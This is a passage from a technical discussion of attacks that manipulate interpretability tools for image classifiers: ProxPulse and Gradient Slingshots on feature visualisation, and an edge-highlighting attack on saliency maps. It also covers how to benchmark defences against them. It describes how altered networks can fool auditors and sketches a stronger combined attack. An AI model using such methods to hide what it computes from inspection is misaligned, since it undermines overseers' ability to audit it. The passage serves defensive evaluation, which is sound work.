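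| ProxPulse, milder accuracy loss | 69.03 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.24 |
| ProxPulse, larger accuracy loss | 58.51 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Gradient Slingshots | 75.13 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.23 |

Gradient Slingshots was clearly better at producing a Dalmatian, and it preserved more accuracy. ProxPulse at 58.51 per cent accuracy failed completely, because the picture still matched the spider label. With ProxPulse at 69.03 per cent, the picture was further from the Dalmatian than before the attack, but its similarity to the spider label had fallen almost as much as under Gradient Slingshots. ProxPulse had apparently hidden the spider without replacing it with the Dalmatian. That would be a partial success for an attacker who only wants to conceal what a neuron detects, though accuracy fell by seven percentage points.

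The networks in the table differ in accuracy, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The trade-off experiments with Gradient Slingshots used the same neuron and target, and gave a CLIP similarity to the Dalmatian of 0.72 at 71.52 per cent accuracy and 0.66 at 66.58 per cent. ProxPulse had a similarity of 0.53 at an accuracy between these two. Gradient Slingshots therefore also achieves higher similarity to the target when the accuracy loss is about equal.

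Even so, the test is somewhat unfair to ProxPulse. Its designers built it to change all the channels of a hidden layer, whereas this test targets one output neuron. It also reduced accuracy much less in their own ResNet-50 experiment, which used different trained weights. Bareeva and colleagues took most of the ProxPulse settings from the original paper, where those settings suited a different task. They tried two balances between changing the picture and preserving accuracy for ProxPulse, but report fifteen for their own attack on this neuron. More tuning might well have narrowed the gap.

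The measures also favour Gradient Slingshots, because they don't include the effect of ProxPulse on top-activating images. ProxPulse could therefore be the harder attack to counter with a defence based on photographs, even though it came second here.

One objection to ProxPulse is that it may change what a unit does. The neuron's AUROC stayed at 1.00 in both ProxPulse tests, so by this measure it still separated wolf spiders from other classes. AUROC is a coarse check, but the result for this neuron does not support the objection.

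### A defence comparison from saliency research

Research on attribution maps, also called saliency maps, is further along and provides a better model for testing defences. Geirhos and colleagues use saliency maps as their example of a cycle in which researchers introduce an interpretability method, others find serious failures, and improved methods follow.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, compared twelve saliency methods under one attack. The attack fine-tunes a network so that its saliency maps highlight the edges of every image instead of the object. One of the methods, GradCAM, is a standard tool that calculates how the score of a single class depends on each part of the image. A network's classifications depend only on differences between scores. If one adds the same function $h(x)$ to every class score, the classifications stay the same, but the gradient of each score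 changes, and GradCAM's map may change with it. DiffGradCAM uses a difference between scores instead. In its "mean" version, the difference for class $c$ among $C$ classes is

$$\Delta_c = y_c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq c} y_j,$$

where $y_c$ is the score of class $c$. Adding $h(x)$ to every score leaves $\Delta_c$ unchanged because the two additions cancel. An attack that changes the differences themselves can still alter the map.

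Piland and colleagues fine-tuned four networks with the attack and calculated saliency maps for 5,000 ImageNet photographs before and after. The table gives the mean squared change in the maps for seven of the methods, so lower values mean more resistance. The methods marked "++" use higher-order derivatives, and "LSE" is a version of DiffGradCAM that gives more weight to the strongest rival class.

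| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| EigenCAM | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.173 |
| HiResCAM | 0.134 | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.083 |
| DiffGradCAM, mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| DiffGradCAM, LSE | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++, mean | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

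On the first three networks, the mean version of DiffGradCAM changed far less than GradCAM did. On ConvNeXt it changed slightly more than GradCAM, and the LSE version did best. (The paper's text lists two of the "++" versions as best on ConvNeXt, but its results show a lower value for the LSE version of plain DiffGradCAM.) Testing only one network could therefore have led to recommending the wrong method for another, which is a good reason to test defences on several architectures.

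In the study's tests on unaltered networks, the mean version of DiffGradCAM differed from GradCAM by less than 0.001, so users lose almost nothing by switching to it when there is no attack. It also takes about as long to run as GradCAM, at roughly 50 milliseconds per map, compared with 1,160 for ScoreCAM, another method tested.

These numbers suggest a detection method that the paper does not test. If GradCAM and the mean version of DiffGradCAM agree on honest networks, a disagreement between them would be a warning sign, and no trusted copy would be necessary. The table is enough to calculate how large the disagreement must be. Taking square roots turns the mean squared changes for ResNet-50 into distances of 0.481 for GradCAM and 0.238 for DiffGradCAM. The original maps were at most 0.032 apart. By the triangle inequality, the altered maps must be at least

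$$0.481 - 0.238 - 0.032 = 0.211$$

apart, which is a mean squared difference of about 0.045. That is at least 45 times the difference on an unaltered network. For ConvNeXt, the same calculation gives no useful lower limit because both methods changed by about the same amount.

The study has gaps that a comparison of defences for feature visualisation should avoid. It includes only one attack and describes no version of it aimed at DiffGradCAM. It compares the attacked networks with the originals but not with networks fine-tuned without an attack, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning alone. In the main text, Piland and colleagues report accuracy after the attack for an iris-recognition task but not for the four ImageNet networks. A method that drew the same map for every network would also get the best possible score, zero, on the study's measure. The comparison on unaltered networks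 partly addresses this problem by showing that the mean version still produces GradCAM's maps.

### Designing a fair test

As of October 2026, there seems to be no shared benchmark of altered and unaltered networks for testing defences of feature visualisation. The only dedicated defence seems to be the photograph check of Bareeva and colleagues. The 2024 version of *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* left defences to future research.

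A benchmark would need several attacks because different defences miss different attacks. Inspecting the architecture might catch all the added units but none of the fine-tuned networks. Comparing visualisations with photographs might work well against Gradient Slingshots but badly against ProxPulse. An average over the attacks would depend mostly on how many of each kind the benchmark contained, so it would be better to report the result for each attack separately.

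The altered networks should also have lost about the same amount of accuracy. A defence could look excellent if it were tested mainly on networks so damaged that an auditor would reject them anyway. A benchmark could, for example, let each attack reduce accuracy by at most one percentage point and give each the same number of attempts to find good settings. For attacks said to preserve the unit's function, it should also limit the change in the unit's activations.

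Checks must also be tested on unaltered networks to measure false alarms, which can make a check unreliable even if it seems accurate. Data from Bareeva and colleagues on ten output neurons of ResNet-50 can illustrate this. Suppose an auditor measures the CLIP similarity between each neuron's visualisation and the name of its class, and flags the neuron if the score is below 0.26. The mean scores were between 0.27 and 0.32 before the attack and between 0.19 and 0.26 after it. If the scores of individual pictures follow a normal distribution with the published standard deviations, this rule flags about 83 per cent of pictures from attacked neurons and 5 per cent from unaltered ones.

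Now apply the rule to a network with 1,000 output neurons, of which an attacker has manipulated one. The auditor makes one picture of each. About 52 of the 999 unaltered neurons will be flagged by mistake, so the probability that a flagged neuron is the manipulated one is

$$\frac{0.83}{0.83 + 52} \approx 0.016,$$

or less than 2 per cent. Most of the false alarms come from neurons whose honest pictures match their names poorly. The rule would flag the unaltered "tiger shark" neuron 31 per cent of the time and the "tench" neuron almost never.

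If the auditor repeats the visualisation ten times per neuron and averages the scores, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.6 per cent and the detection rate stays near 85 per cent. There would then be about six false alarms, and a flagged neuron would have roughly a one in eight chance of being the manipulated one. These figures are rough because the published scores have only two decimal places and the threshold was chosen on the same ten neurons. A benchmark should set the threshold on some networks and test it on others. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent would require testing about 3,000 unaltered units without a single false alarm.

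Some of the unattacked networks used to test a defence should have gone through ordinary fine-tuning, pruning or quantisation. Otherwise a defence that detects any change of weights would score perfectly, even though it would flag every legitimate update. Each attack should also be repeated on several networks, not just tested with many visualisations from one attacked network, because chance affects how well fine-tuning works.

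The hardest requirement is to test a defence against attackers who know about it. A study that had tested visual circuits only against ProxPulse could have recommended them as a defence, but they proved much less robust to CircuitBreaker, an attack aimed at circuits. An equivalent test of the photograph check would use an attack that combines the precise false picture of Gradient Slingshots with ProxPulse's effect on top-activating images, while losing no more accuracy than either does at its best. Nobody has yet shown that such an attack is possible on a large network, so it remains unclear how much the photographs would protect against an attacker who expected the auditor to look at them.
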